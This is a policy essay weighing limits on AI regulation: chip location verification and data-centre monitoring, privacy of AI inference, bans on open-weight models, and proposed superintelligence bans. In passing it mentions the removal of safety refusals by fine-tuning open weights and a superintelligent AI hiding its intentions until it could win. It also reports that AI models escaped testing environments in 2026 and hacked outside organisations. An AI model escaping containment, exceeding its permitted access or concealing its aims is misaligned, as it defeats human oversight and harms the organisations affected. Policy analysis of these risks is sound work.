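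Much of the technology is still unfinished. Nvidia plans to verify the location of chips at cloud companies outside the United States, but has given no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the tool can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best. This would usually show which country a chip was in, but not whether it was in the licensed building. Alexander thought the tools for monitoring data centres would take one or two years to get ready. Perrigo's *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (2026) describes the engineers developing such tools as a small group.

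Without verification tools, an agreement would have to be harsher. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, thinks that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification would let the data centres restart. Monitoring is therefore partly a substitute for prohibition, and someone who objects to both has to explain how else a country could know that its rival was keeping the agreement.

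### Why phones and laptops stay free

Under Plan A, nobody would need a licence for a phone or laptop. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one leading model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, linked together. Small chips are much less useful for this than their raw speed suggests, because they have little memory and communicate slowly. According to Alexander, the largest successful training run spread across many places was only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model's, and even that used AI chips. He can just about imagine the Chinese government enlisting 5–10% of the world's devices, but not doing so in secret.

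Consumer and AI hardware overlap somewhat. Alexander's rule of thumb is that an H100 costs $40,000, so a cheaper device does not contain one. But IAPS's *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?* points out that some gaming graphics cards are suitable for some of the same heavy computing and are largely exempt from export controls. Anyone enforcing the plan would have to decide which of these cards count as AI chips.

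The plan also covers the possibility that AI makes the economy grow very fast. Factories might then produce so many phones and computers that somebody could secretly gather enough of them to train AI. If production seemed likely to reach about twice its current level, governments might introduce cap-and-trade, which limits total production and lets companies buy and sell quotas. They could instead require manufacturers to redesign consumer chips so that nobody could use them to train AI, or combine the two by applying quotas only to chips with the old design. Alexander says that without an AI-driven boom, the world's consumer computing power would double by the mid-2030s. Buyers might then pay a tax, but they still wouldn't need a licence.

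This does well on the three tests for a limiting principle. It rules out licences for home computers, which somebody might really propose. People who disagree about the risk can all apply it by counting devices. It also states in advance what would change the rule and roughly how, which MIRI's draft treaty does not do for its cap on training.

However, the trigger depends on hardware alone. Doubling the number of devices in the world halves the share a secret project needs, and so does an algorithm that halves the necessary computing. At the threefold annual rate of progress that MIRI assumes in its treaty, algorithms would achieve that halving in about seven and a half months. After about four years at that rate, a secret project could match one of today's leading models with 0.05–0.1% of the world's present devices. Plan A is meant to slow research on algorithms, and if efficiency grew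 by only 10% a year, the halving would take about seven years. But leaving home computers unrestricted would then depend on restricting research.

Alexander accepts that better chips and algorithms will eventually make a trustless deal impossible. He thinks governments could slow this process cheaply, but stopping it could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions" or a general economic slowdown. Plan A is meant to avoid both by finishing its work before such a deal becomes impossible, which is one reason it delays superintelligence only until 2040. A supporter of Plan A can therefore oppose monitoring homes without claiming that restrictions on data centres would work forever.

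It is less clear that this limit would hold if the time proved too short. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader argued that the plan does too little to stop people from publishing an algorithm efficient enough to make AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict the sharing of AI research and, if possible, make it illegal to start a laboratory or train a researcher. One of the plan's authors replied that restricting speech is generally bad and would probably make it harder for the public to assess AI's risks. But the author was "open to doing the more hardcore thing" if the political will appeared and they could find a way to reduce the downsides. This is a reasonable way to weigh the tradeoffs, but it makes the plan's limit depend on political conditions.

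The monitoring would also extend beyond chips. In the story's 2030s, the participating countries confine AI-assisted economic growth to special zones, which all of them monitor heavily. They do this so that no country can outgrow and crush its rivals, and so that nobody can turn the technology behind a cancer cure into a biological weapon. Haldar predicted that a body created to inspect data centres would move on to other technologies. Here the plan's own supporters propose expanding the monitoring, though for a separate reason.

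### Alexander's comparison with controlled medicines

Alexander argues that a regulation can do harm by depriving people of something they want, or because enforcing it leads to a wider loss of liberty. The US ban on cocaine did both, depriving people of the drug and leading to unannounced police raids, stop-and-frisk searches and violent cartels. He thinks the rules on AI chips would do little of either. They might raise the price of chips by a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by about 30% a year.

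His main comparison is with potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax. US manufacturers and pharmacies must register, submit to inspections and protect their stock. The rules cause shortages and greatly aggravate doctors and patients, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14, and few people would say the rules have made America a dystopia. Chip factories should be easier to regulate because there are fewer of them and larger companies own them.

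He roughly estimates that Plan A would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of regulatory burden among US industries to about the 95th. A footnote gives his own guess as 40th to 75th and a chip expert's as 20th to 95th. He adds that US rules introduced in January 2026 already go far by requiring chip makers to check their customers' identities and certify the physical security of their customers' customers. As far as he knows, none of the people who called Plan A dystopian had commented on those rules.

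The comparison is persuasive for factories, resale and physical security. It shows that a government can trace a dangerous product through a few large companies without creating a police state. But it covers only part of Plan A, which would let China halt American data centres. No foreign government has that power over American pharmacies. The rules on medicines also include some surveillance of private individuals, because pharmacies must record each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult.

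A more serious problem is that the percentile measures the burden on the chip industry. Inspectors who could read every conversation with an AI might cost a chip maker no more than inspectors who could see only the size of each training run, so even an accurate estimate could be a poor guide to the loss of privacy.

### How much AI use would be private

The main privacy criticism of the plan appeared in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. It concerns *inference*, which means running a finished model to answer questions or do work. Under Plan A, almost all inference would happen in monitored data centres, partly because the plan would also ban new open-weight models. Governments could connect optical taps, which copy the data passing through fibre-optic cables, and get the contents in readable form.

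The essay points out that under the plan, nearly the whole economy is expected to run on AI, with people using it to manage businesses, design products and plan political campaigns. A government that could read all of this would know far more than one that could read only people's emails. The essay compares such access to a government having physical access to every file on your computer.

Plan A includes some protection through *zero data retention*, a policy under which an AI provider does not store users' prompts and answers. But the plan caps the computing power available under this policy. The last column of the table assumes that every category reaches its cap.

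| Type of inference | Worldwide cap, in H100-equivalents | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Zero data retention for consumers | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero data retention | 100 million | 0.1% |
| No zero data retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The first category amounts to one H100-equivalent for every 80,000 of the world's about 8 billion people. More efficient models would do more with this computing power, but according to the LessWrong essay, only comparatively weak AIs could run in this category. Fully private use could not keep growing with overall AI use unless governments raised the cap.

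These numbers weaken one of Alexander's arguments. He notes that AI companies already monitor what people write. In one case, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to tell the police about a user who later killed eight people in Canada. He thinks people who dislike this monitoring should welcome Plan A because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. That would be a considerable improvement for the conversations it covered, but under these caps it would cover very few.

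A reader of the LessWrong essay doubted that Plan A would make privacy worse, since the US government can in theory already monitor any conversation that passes through a company's servers. Another reader answered that officials currently have to ask the company for its records and give a good reason to suspect wrongdoing. They might lie about the reason, but they still need the company's cooperation. This matters because a company can refuse, go to court or tell the public, and an optical tap would provide no such check.

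The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the plan's proposals violate at least the spirit of the First and Fourth Amendments, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but considers its proposals "profoundly authoritarian". Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reproduces their exchange in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026). He replies that free countries already tolerate worse intrusions to collect income tax and fight the war on drugs. He also thinks Naam is comparing the plan with a world in which AI advances at full speed and nothing goes seriously wrong.

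Much of this disagreement is about the risk. Naam says he would change his mind if he saw evidence that AI could improve very rapidly, escape control and plausibly turn against people. Mowshowitz thinks that without major restrictions we will probably all die. Someone who agrees with Mowshowitz can still ask whether preventing this requires governments to have readable copies of nearly everyone's conversations.

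### Who decides what the chips may run

The LessWrong essay also describes Plan A as only half a deal. The plan explains in detail how governments would see what each other's chips were doing, but not how they would decide what to forbid.

In one episode in the plan, set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on *continual learning*, which would allow an AI to go on learning after its release. This would be very valuable, but it would undermine safety checks that study a model before release. American regulators want to ban it, but Chinese regulators don't. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too. In general, the participating countries ban whatever a majority of them considers unsafe, with each country's opinion weighted by its bargaining power.

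The essay's author objects that countries sign agreements largely to avoid settling disputes in this way. The World Trade Organization, for example, has a procedure meant to produce different results from a contest of strength. Governments would also be reluctant to let a rival cripple their economy before agreeing on how to settle disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that even a loose arrangement with public research would be better than the present race.

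Plan A limits which machines governments may monitor, but not which uses of those machines they may forbid. For example, nothing in the chip rules would prevent both governments from banning the use of AI to organise protests.

The plan relies instead on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which either country can disable the other's chips but must expect the same in return. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, considers this a big improvement on a system in which a few powerful actors could cut off people they disliked while exempting themselves. He is right that the threat of retaliation discourages abuse without requiring anyone to be virtuous.

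The deterrent might still fail. The LessWrong essay suggests that a country whose economy depended less on AI chips could gain an advantage by getting everyone's chips disabled. Nuclear deterrence also has a fairly clear signal, because radar stations can detect missiles in flight, whereas the sign that a rival's AI was becoming dangerous might be a disputed judgement by a panel of experts. The lead-time argument rests on the premise that warning signs may be absent or hidden. If they are, each government would struggle to know when a threat to disable the other's chips was justified.

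### Whether the limits depend on goodwill

Plan A's author replied that the rival plans, including an unrestricted race and an attempt to sabotage China's AI projects, are worse on surveillance. Under those plans, fewer companies and countries would have leading AI systems and the public would know less about how companies trained them, so governments could abuse AI more easily. The author thought that only "Plan S", a complete shutdown of AI development, might plausibly be less worrying. Governments might adopt Plan A and then drop its privacy rules, but the author thought this counted against the other plans too.

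This is a good reason to prefer Plan A to an unrestricted race. But it doesn't limit how much surveillance is justified, because the same reasoning would support any amount as long as every alternative involved a little more.

The author also made a potentially more useful concession, that Plan A "would still work OK" without the ban on open weights and with zero data retention for a much larger share of AI use. If so, the low caps on private use are hard to reconcile with the least restrictive means test. If "OK" means somewhat less safe, the authors would need to say how much safety the low caps provide. Otherwise they should raise the caps.

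Raising the caps would not ensure that governments respected them. The LessWrong essay notes that the deal has elaborate arrangements for keeping countries in it but none for enforcing zero data retention. Its author calls the privacy rules "completely detachable" and expects governments to drop them. Alexander also concedes that a less idealistic government could adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and leave out those that spread it, such as the requirement that companies publish their research.

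A reader of the essay generalized the point. The governments running any plan that avoids concentrating power could follow the same plan but keep the power for themselves, and the reader argued that this would always be the rational choice. "Always" is too strong, since courts and voters sometimes force governments to give up power, as happened with US controls on encryption. Plan A's author answered that a group of governments, some of them democratic, would be much less bad than a single dictator. But the reader also asked why China would agree to keep the privacy rules, which is a good question.

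Mutual inspection works when each government has a reason to object if the other breaks a rule. The limits in Plan A differ greatly in this respect.

| Limit | Who could detect a breach | Would they have a reason to stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| No secret training in licensed data centres | The rival country's auditors | Yes, because they could fall behind |
| No unprovoked halting of the rival's chips | The rival government, at once | Yes, and it could retaliate |
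| No licences for phones and laptops | Everyone who buys one | Yes, through elections and courts where these work |
| No storage of private conversations | Perhaps only the provider and its government | The rival government has little reason to care |

The first two limits come from the design of the agreement. The third depends on ordinary politics, but a breach would be obvious. The fourth depends mostly on the governments' goodwill, since China would lose nothing if American officials read Americans' conversations, and both governments might prefer to drop the rule.

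Better engineering could reduce this dependence. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that separates collecting evidence from examining it. Equipment on the network cables produces hashes, which are short codes computed from the data. Changing the data later would change its hash, so inspectors can hold the hashes without reading the contents. They choose a random sample of the records and check it on computers with no outside connection. This could let a government enforce limits on training without keeping a readable copy of every conversation.

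But the overview describes the system as "a versatile platform" for many kinds of verification. The same equipment could check for a forbidden training run or a forbidden use of an approved model, so the hardware does not determine how much governments will monitor.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* addresses part of this problem by proposing tamper-resistant chips that enforce rules such as a maximum number of FLOP for a training run. Several parties would set and update the rules through a cryptographically secure process, so that nobody could impose a restriction the others had not accepted. This would stop one government from secretly adding its own rule, but the United States and China could still agree to a rule they both wanted.

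The process would protect users only if changes also needed approval from somebody with a reason to refuse, such as an independent court or a country whose citizens relied on the service. A reader of the LessWrong essay suggested that something similar might develop without a formal rule. In the reader's view, European governments would audit one another's systems because they would want to use AI for state secrets, and companies with less capable models might compete on privacy. The essay's author doubted that governments would extend such protection to foreigners and had more faith in start-ups.

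The AI Futures Project has not settled these questions. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, says the team is especially uncertain about how the United States should govern itself under the plan, including how it should structure AI regulation. A government could still start installing the monitoring equipment before anyone has decided who can veto a change in its use.

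## Restrictions on open-weight models

Plan A would let people keep their laptops but stop companies from training new open-weight models. Supporters of such restrictions can propose that governments restrict in advance only what nobody can undo, a limit that does not depend on anyone's estimate of the chance of extinction. Publishing a model's weights falls under that limit because the company cannot take them back, whereas it can later withdraw access to a model it sells through its own service.

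### What makes a release permanent

If a hosted model proves dangerous, the company can add filters, close accounts or withdraw it, as the US government temporarily forced Anthropic to do with Claude Fable in 2026.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains why a release removes these options. The developer can stop distributing the weights, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on. They can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see what they do with it. They can also remove its safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests only late in its training, and anyone with the weights can undo this by training it a little further on examples in which it complies. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*,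 thousands of models without their safeguards are already in circulation.

Irreversibility has advantages as a limiting principle. People who disagree about the risk of extinction can agree that nobody can recall published weights, and better algorithms will not change that. The principle also gives no reason to restrict hosted AI, so it is not an argument against AI in general.

Taken literally, though, this argument would forbid the release of any model, even one that only plays chess, because every publication is permanent. Proponents therefore limit it to dangerous models. Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, told Canadian parliamentarians that developers should open all the models they can that don't carry risks such as helping someone create an unprecedentedly powerful bioweapon, according to the record on openparliament.ca.

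Bourgon's condition is reasonable, but someone has to establish that a model does not carry those risks. If dangerous abilities can stay hidden, as the lead-time argument assumes, no test can fully rule them out. A released model can also become more dangerous later, when users find better ways to adapt it or let it use more computing power on each problem. A sufficiently cautious regulator would then refuse every capable model, and a limit that initially singled out permanent releases would cover all future open models that anyone strongly wanted.

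The permanence of a release also doesn't fully explain which releases proponents would allow. Plan A would require companies to publish their algorithms, even though *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that algorithmic progress is irreversible because nobody can wipe a discovery from people's memories. Proponents treat weights differently because removing the refusals from a finished model takes far less computing power than training a new model from published code. This is a good reason, but it depends on how easy misuse would be, which changes as computing gets cheaper.

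### Permanent releases and recoverable harms

Releasing a model's weights can be permanent without causing permanent harm. Scott Alexander relies on this difference in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He thinks advocates should press for early action only when waiting for the first warning would be too late. The risk of a superintelligent AI taking over meets this test, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was confident of winning.

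The risk of criminals using open models to hack people does not pass the test. Alexander expects that they might do billions of dollars of damage, and that governments would then panic and ban open weights long before the internet collapsed. He is more worried about bioterrorism but reaches the same conclusion. The median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism events killed no one, and AI will make terrorists twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective. He expects the first few deaths to bring about a ban.

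This is a better limit than permanence alone. It rules out an early ban that some people want and reserves the lead-time argument for harms that might come without warning. Alexander's reasons are partly tactical, since he thinks a fight over open weights would use up safety advocates' political capital and fail anyway.

The main weakness is that a ban after the first attack would only cover later models. If the government took a year to pass it, attackers could keep using every model released in the meantime. This may be tolerable for hacking, because software companies can fix the flaws that attackers use, but a contagious pathogen could do enormous damage in a single attack. Alexander concedes that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that AI might go from increasing terrorists' abilities slightly to increasing them hugely without any attempt in between.

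He is less worried about an open model taking over by itself, partly because closed models are ahead. If developers had made the closed models safe, they would have time to prepare for an unsafe open one. He put the lead at about six months and expected it to last, because it had held for several years. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* puts the American lead over China at perhaps eight months, and most open models are Chinese.

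Six to eight months is enough time to test a closed model and warn people about what open models will soon be able to do, but probably not enough for a government to draft and pass a law from scratch. Relying on the gap therefore works only if the government has already planned its response.

### The marginal risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues developed a competing limit, based on *marginal risk*. This is the extra harm that society faces because a model is open, compared with closed models or technology that people already have. For example, an open model that repeats biological facts from Wikipedia adds little to the risk of bioterrorism, however alarming the facts sound. The test has six steps:

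1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of this risk exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Give evidence of how much risk open models add.
5. Consider how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven studies of misuse, on subjects including phishing, disinformation and bioweapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six was enough on its own to show that open models increased the risk, not that the six were wrong.

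They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk to be low for the use of AI to find software flaws automatically, because attackers had used automated tools for years and defenders could use AI too, with better access to their own systems. But they found a considerable marginal risk for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People can adapt an open model to depict a particular person, run it on a phone or laptop and easily get around any safeguards, and plausible defences seem hard to find.

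The test can therefore support a restriction or count against one, using evidence that people with very different views of extinction can examine. Its conclusions can also become outdated. The finding about software flaws depended on an explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Alexander now describes AI as very good, and perhaps superhuman, at hacking, so anyone repeating the exercise could not take that assumption for granted. The sixth step helps by making such assumptions visible.

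People who accept the lead-time argument will object mainly to the fourth step, because they worry about harms that may not produce good evidence until they occur. Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this objection. They say their framework does not account for "unknown unknowns", and they leave out AI takeover scenarios, which they call speculative. They also say the framework alone cannot settle whether to release a model, since it provides no way to weigh the risks against the benefits.

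A failure to find marginal risk can therefore mean that the risk is small or that nobody knows how to measure it. In the second case, what a government should do depends on who has the burden of proof. The test could block most powerful models if developers had to show that a release would add little risk, but companies could release nearly all of them if the government had to show that a release would add a lot. The six steps do not assign the burden, so two people could agree on every step and still disagree about the release.

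Comparing new models with existing ones also creates a problem, because the baseline can rise with each release. OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss after concluding that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing models. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* calls this approach "a moving target" and notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations. If regulators allowed every release that added no more than 5% to the existing danger, the danger could more than double after 15 releases.

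Regulators could prevent this by measuring every release against the tools available in a fixed year. But they would then ban new models that were no more dangerous than ones people had already downloaded, which would protect nobody. A fixed baseline works only if regulators apply it before the first dangerous release, so the marginal risk test does not entirely remove the need to act early.

### Plan A's ban and its substitute

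Under Plan A, the United States and China would stop large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030. Alexander writes in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that nobody would hunt for existing models or search people's computers. The ban would work because the few companies able to train such models would stop doing so.

He calls this a real loss of freedom, but suggests that it might be small. The most recent open models cost more than $100 million to train. If a leading model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may not want to give it away. If so, there would be few releases for the ban to prevent, and it would do little harm or good.

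Companies would have to publish the research behind their models instead of the weights. Any company with the same computing power could then build a comparable AI, and no single government could censor them all. The plan predicts that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leading laboratory's computing power. This would spread power among companies and governments, but published algorithms would be little use to someone who wanted to run a private model at home.

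Alexander doubts that even the spread of AI among countries would protect users much. In theory, a government would need something like China's internet firewall to keep its citizens from using foreign AI, but he says that the United States can simply tell foreign companies to exclude Americans, and they comply.

*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also argues that published research would be better than weights for checking whether an AI secretly serves somebody else, because people can read training code and data, whereas weights are still mostly uninterpretable numbers. Krier, who works for an AI company, considers it misleading to present the plan as more open when it bans open weights. He adds that computing power has become more important relative to algorithms, and that compulsory disclosure would discourage companies from inventing new algorithms. The response says this effect is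 intended, because slower algorithmic progress is one of the plan's aims.

Some readers disputed the point about checking. One would rather have the weights for an audit today because more of the established methods for examining a model's internal workings need only the weights. Another expected weights to become more important as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Inspecting the code and data would not necessarily reveal what such a model had learned. A co-author then acknowledged that most of the training data would stay in a database that outsiders could not fully audit. The substitute is thus less transparent than the original argument suggested, though the first reader thought nobody should be very confident about which kind of access is better.

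In the discussion of *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of Plan A's authors conceded that the plan would still work without the ban, so the ban needs its own justification. Under the marginal rule, its supporters have to show that the extra safety it provides outweighs its drawbacks, and they cannot count the benefits of the whole plan.

The AI Futures Project's own priorities make this harder. In an interview with Lawfare, its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, ranked loss of control first among the problems the plan is meant to solve, concentration of power second and terrorists with bioweapons fifth. Banning open weights would help against bioterrorism but could make concentration of power worse. It would also help prevent loss of control by denying secret projects a finished model to start from. According to the plan, leaked weights would greatly accelerate such projects, though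 not necessarily with fatal results.

### Howard's argument about power

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, made an early and influential case against such bans in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards and possibly licences for the most advanced models. The paper also suggested that it might be prudent not to open-source potentially dangerous capabilities until developers could show that deployment was safe.

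Howard starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee the harmless use of a general-purpose tool, whether it is a pen, a computer or an AI model. To guarantee safety, a government would therefore have to limit the public to a restricted service. But the companies running the service would keep full access and could use it to build better models faster than anyone else. If AI became extremely powerful, these companies could become more powerful than any state. People who wanted that power would try to steal the weights or get into senior positions at the companies and the regulator.

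He then argues that the restrictions are unnecessary if AI never becomes powerful enough to threaten society, and that if it does, they give a few people control of it, with effects that "may turn out to be impossible to undo".

This is a serious problem for the limit based on permanence. Banning open weights and allowing them could both have irreversible effects, even though the ban seems more cautious. Nobody can recall a released model. A legislature can repeal a ban, but if the ban had already allowed a few companies to dominate the economy and politics, repeal would not restore the earlier balance. Steel's consistency test requires anyone who wants to avoid irreversible steps to compare both possibilities.

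Howard's two possibilities leave out an important third, in which AI helps a small group kill many people but isn't powerful enough to let its owners rule everyone else. Restricting access could then prevent a disaster while doing moderate political harm. Howard would answer that most people are not malicious and would use open models to protect one another. This answer is persuasive where defence is about as easy as attack, but much less so for pandemics, because defenders might need months to make and distribute a vaccine.

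Open weights may also spread power less than he hopes. Users still need chips to run the models, and Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open models would reduce concentration in the markets for computing and specialised hardware. The supply of the best open models also depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, choosing to publish models that are expensive to develop.

Howard would regulate the use of AI but not its development. He supports disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and better protection for equipment such as DNA printers. He argues that development cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But developers use models when they test them, and according to the Lawfare interview, models from Anthropic and OpenAI broke out of their testing environments in 2026 and hacked outside organisations. These incidents support some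 regulation of development, though they give no reason to single out open weights.

More recent arguments for openness put less weight on the collapse of society and more on everyday control. In a letter joined by over a hundred other companies, Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights give Americans more control over the technology they rely on. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, describes how Anthropic altered a model's behaviour without telling users and reversed course after researchers objected. The incident shows that a company that can fix a dangerous hosted model at any time can also change it in ways its users don't want.

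### Safety research without open weights

Critics also argue that a ban would slow research that could make AI safe. Kapoor and colleagues say that outside researchers need weights for several kinds of work on security, safety and how models function internally. Some experiments require a model without safeguards, and others cannot be repeated once a company retires a hosted model. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, reports that researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins used the weights, internal representations and training data of its Olmo models. In *Against Doom & Pause AI*, Gyges quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who says that banning open models would "severely hamper" outsiders' work on alignment, or getting AI to do what people intend.

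A ban on new releases would leave existing open models available for research, but those models would become less and less like the most advanced systems. Under Plan A, outsiders could instead pay to run experiments on new models inside monitored data centres. This might give them better access to the best models than they have now, since the leading companies keep those closed. But their research would then depend on a government programme, which is a drawback for anyone investigating the government or the companies it favours.

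*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends "selective openness" as a middle course, partly to keep safe openness possible when models are more capable and harder to govern. Developers who begin cautiously can release more later. This argument is weaker if nobody has a reason to relax the restrictions, and a company making money from a closed model may not have one.

### Removing dangerous knowledge before release

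A less restrictive approach is to change what a model learns and then publish the model. For example, a developer could leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. This should be harder to reverse than a trained refusal, because a user would have to teach the model the missing knowledge rather than get it to use knowledge it already has.

Anthropic's position might fit this approach. Alexander reports that the company did not sign the letter supporting open weights, but said it supported "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities". He also says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Those abilities may be difficult to remove, because much of hacking is ordinary programming and problem-solving, and removing those skills would make the model worse at the work most customers want. Removing capabilities may work better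 against biological weapons, where an attacker is more likely to need specialised facts.

Under the least restrictive means test, a ban is disproportionate if removing material from the training data would make a model safe enough. A developer could investigate this by training one version of a model with the material and one without it, then comparing their scores on tests of hacking or biology. Even if the difference were small, a government that accepts Alexander's test could prefer removing the material to a ban, because removal might make some attacks harder while people wait to see how much damage open models do.

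## Bans that name only superintelligence

Some campaigners would prohibit superintelligence and leave other AI alone, much as a developer might leave hacking out of a model's training data to remove that one ability and keep the rest. This looks like the simplest limit available. Someone who feared losing medical software or a coding assistant could object to any extension of the ban by pointing out that neither is superintelligent.

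### The 2025 statement

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The signatories included Bengio and people who agree on little else, such as Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, and Susan Rice, who advised Barack Obama on national security. They described superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, and welcomed the health and prosperity that other AI tools might bring.

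In its 2023 letter, the institute had asked for a halt to everything more powerful than GPT-4, which would have covered every leading model since. The 2025 statement opposes only superintelligence, so people who like today's chatbots could sign it. As a limiting principle, it clearly rules out some restrictions. Its threshold is also more stable than a compute cap, because it depends on human abilities, which hardly change while chips and algorithms improve.

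A ban that names only superintelligence would be hard to apply. People who disagree about the risk of extinction could probably agree on whether a machine outperforms every human, but only once the machine exists. The statement doesn't explain how anyone would recognise a forbidden project before it was finished. That omission is acceptable in a short public appeal, but a criminal law would need a way to identify such projects.

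### Aguirre's three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, distinguishes development that governments must prohibit, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, from powerful general systems that they must manage. He argues that prohibitions need definitions that are "as crisp as possible" and practical to enforce, whereas strong institutions can handle grey areas in the systems they manage.

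Aguirre doesn't think anyone can draw a crisp line around artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI about as capable as humans in general. He therefore relies mainly on caps on computing power to prevent superintelligence. For systems below those caps, he proposes a three-part test, because he thinks the most acute risks come from AI that combines high autonomy, great generality and high intelligence. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant may be general and autonomous but too weak to do much harm, and a very capable general system may hardly act on its own.

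The developer of a system with all three properties would face *strict liability*, which means paying for any harm the system causes, even if the developer took reasonable care. In some cases, individuals could also face criminal liability. A developer could return to ordinary, fault-based liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Aguirre expects most companies would then choose not to build full AGI until they could make it trustworthy.

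Requiring all three properties makes the test much narrower than requiring at least one. Suppose 30% of AI systems had each property and the properties were independent. Then 2.7% of systems would have all three (0.3³), while 66% would have at least one (1 − 0.7³). In reality the properties tend to occur together in the most advanced models, which suits Aguirre's purpose because the test then covers those models and no others.

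The leading models arguably have all three properties already, so the test no longer singles out hypothetical systems. This is a limited problem because a company that meets the test mainly takes on more responsibility for damage, and it can claim an exemption if it has good evidence of safety. A slightly misplaced threshold does much more harm when people who cross it go to prison.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

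Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that legislators in the United States and Britain have proposed bans. The American bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493), which Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced in September 2026. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, a system counts as superintelligent under the bill if it exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

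Sanders had described superintelligence more narrowly when he announced the plan three weeks earlier. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes him calling it "an artificial mind smarter than any human", able to operate beyond our control. But *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary he and Casar released before introducing the bill, included systems that only matched human performance, or that someone could easily modify to do so.

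| Definition | Standard of comparison | Range of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 statement | Significantly outperforms all humans | Essentially all cognitive tasks |
| Sanders's announcement | Smarter than any human | Not specified |
| Sponsors' early summary | Matches or exceeds human performance | A broad range |
| Bill as introduced | Exceeds human performance | Most |

These differences affect which models a ban would cover. A model that beats an average adult at 80 tasks out of 100 and the best expert at 30 would fall well short of the 2025 statement's definition. Under the bill, it would be superintelligent if "human performance" means an average adult's, but not if it means the best expert's. The early summary might have covered a product already on sale, since OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of Sanders's announcement and the company's president said it could qualify as AGI.

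The second way of qualifying is harder to apply, because someone would have to judge whether an AI could defeat humanity. People who put the risk of extinction at one in a million disagree with those who put it at 5% partly over this question.

The bill also covers less capable systems. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe the list, which includes the capacity to:

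- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions.

The bill bars anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of six listed traits, and it counts a company's purely internal use as deployment. Aguirre's design, by contrast, applies its strictest rules only to systems that combine several properties. If each of the six traits occurred independently in 30% of systems, the bill would ban 88% of systems.

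Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the penalties reach 20 years in prison in some cases. Sanders and Casar compare these with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Their summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which normally means the government dissolves the company.

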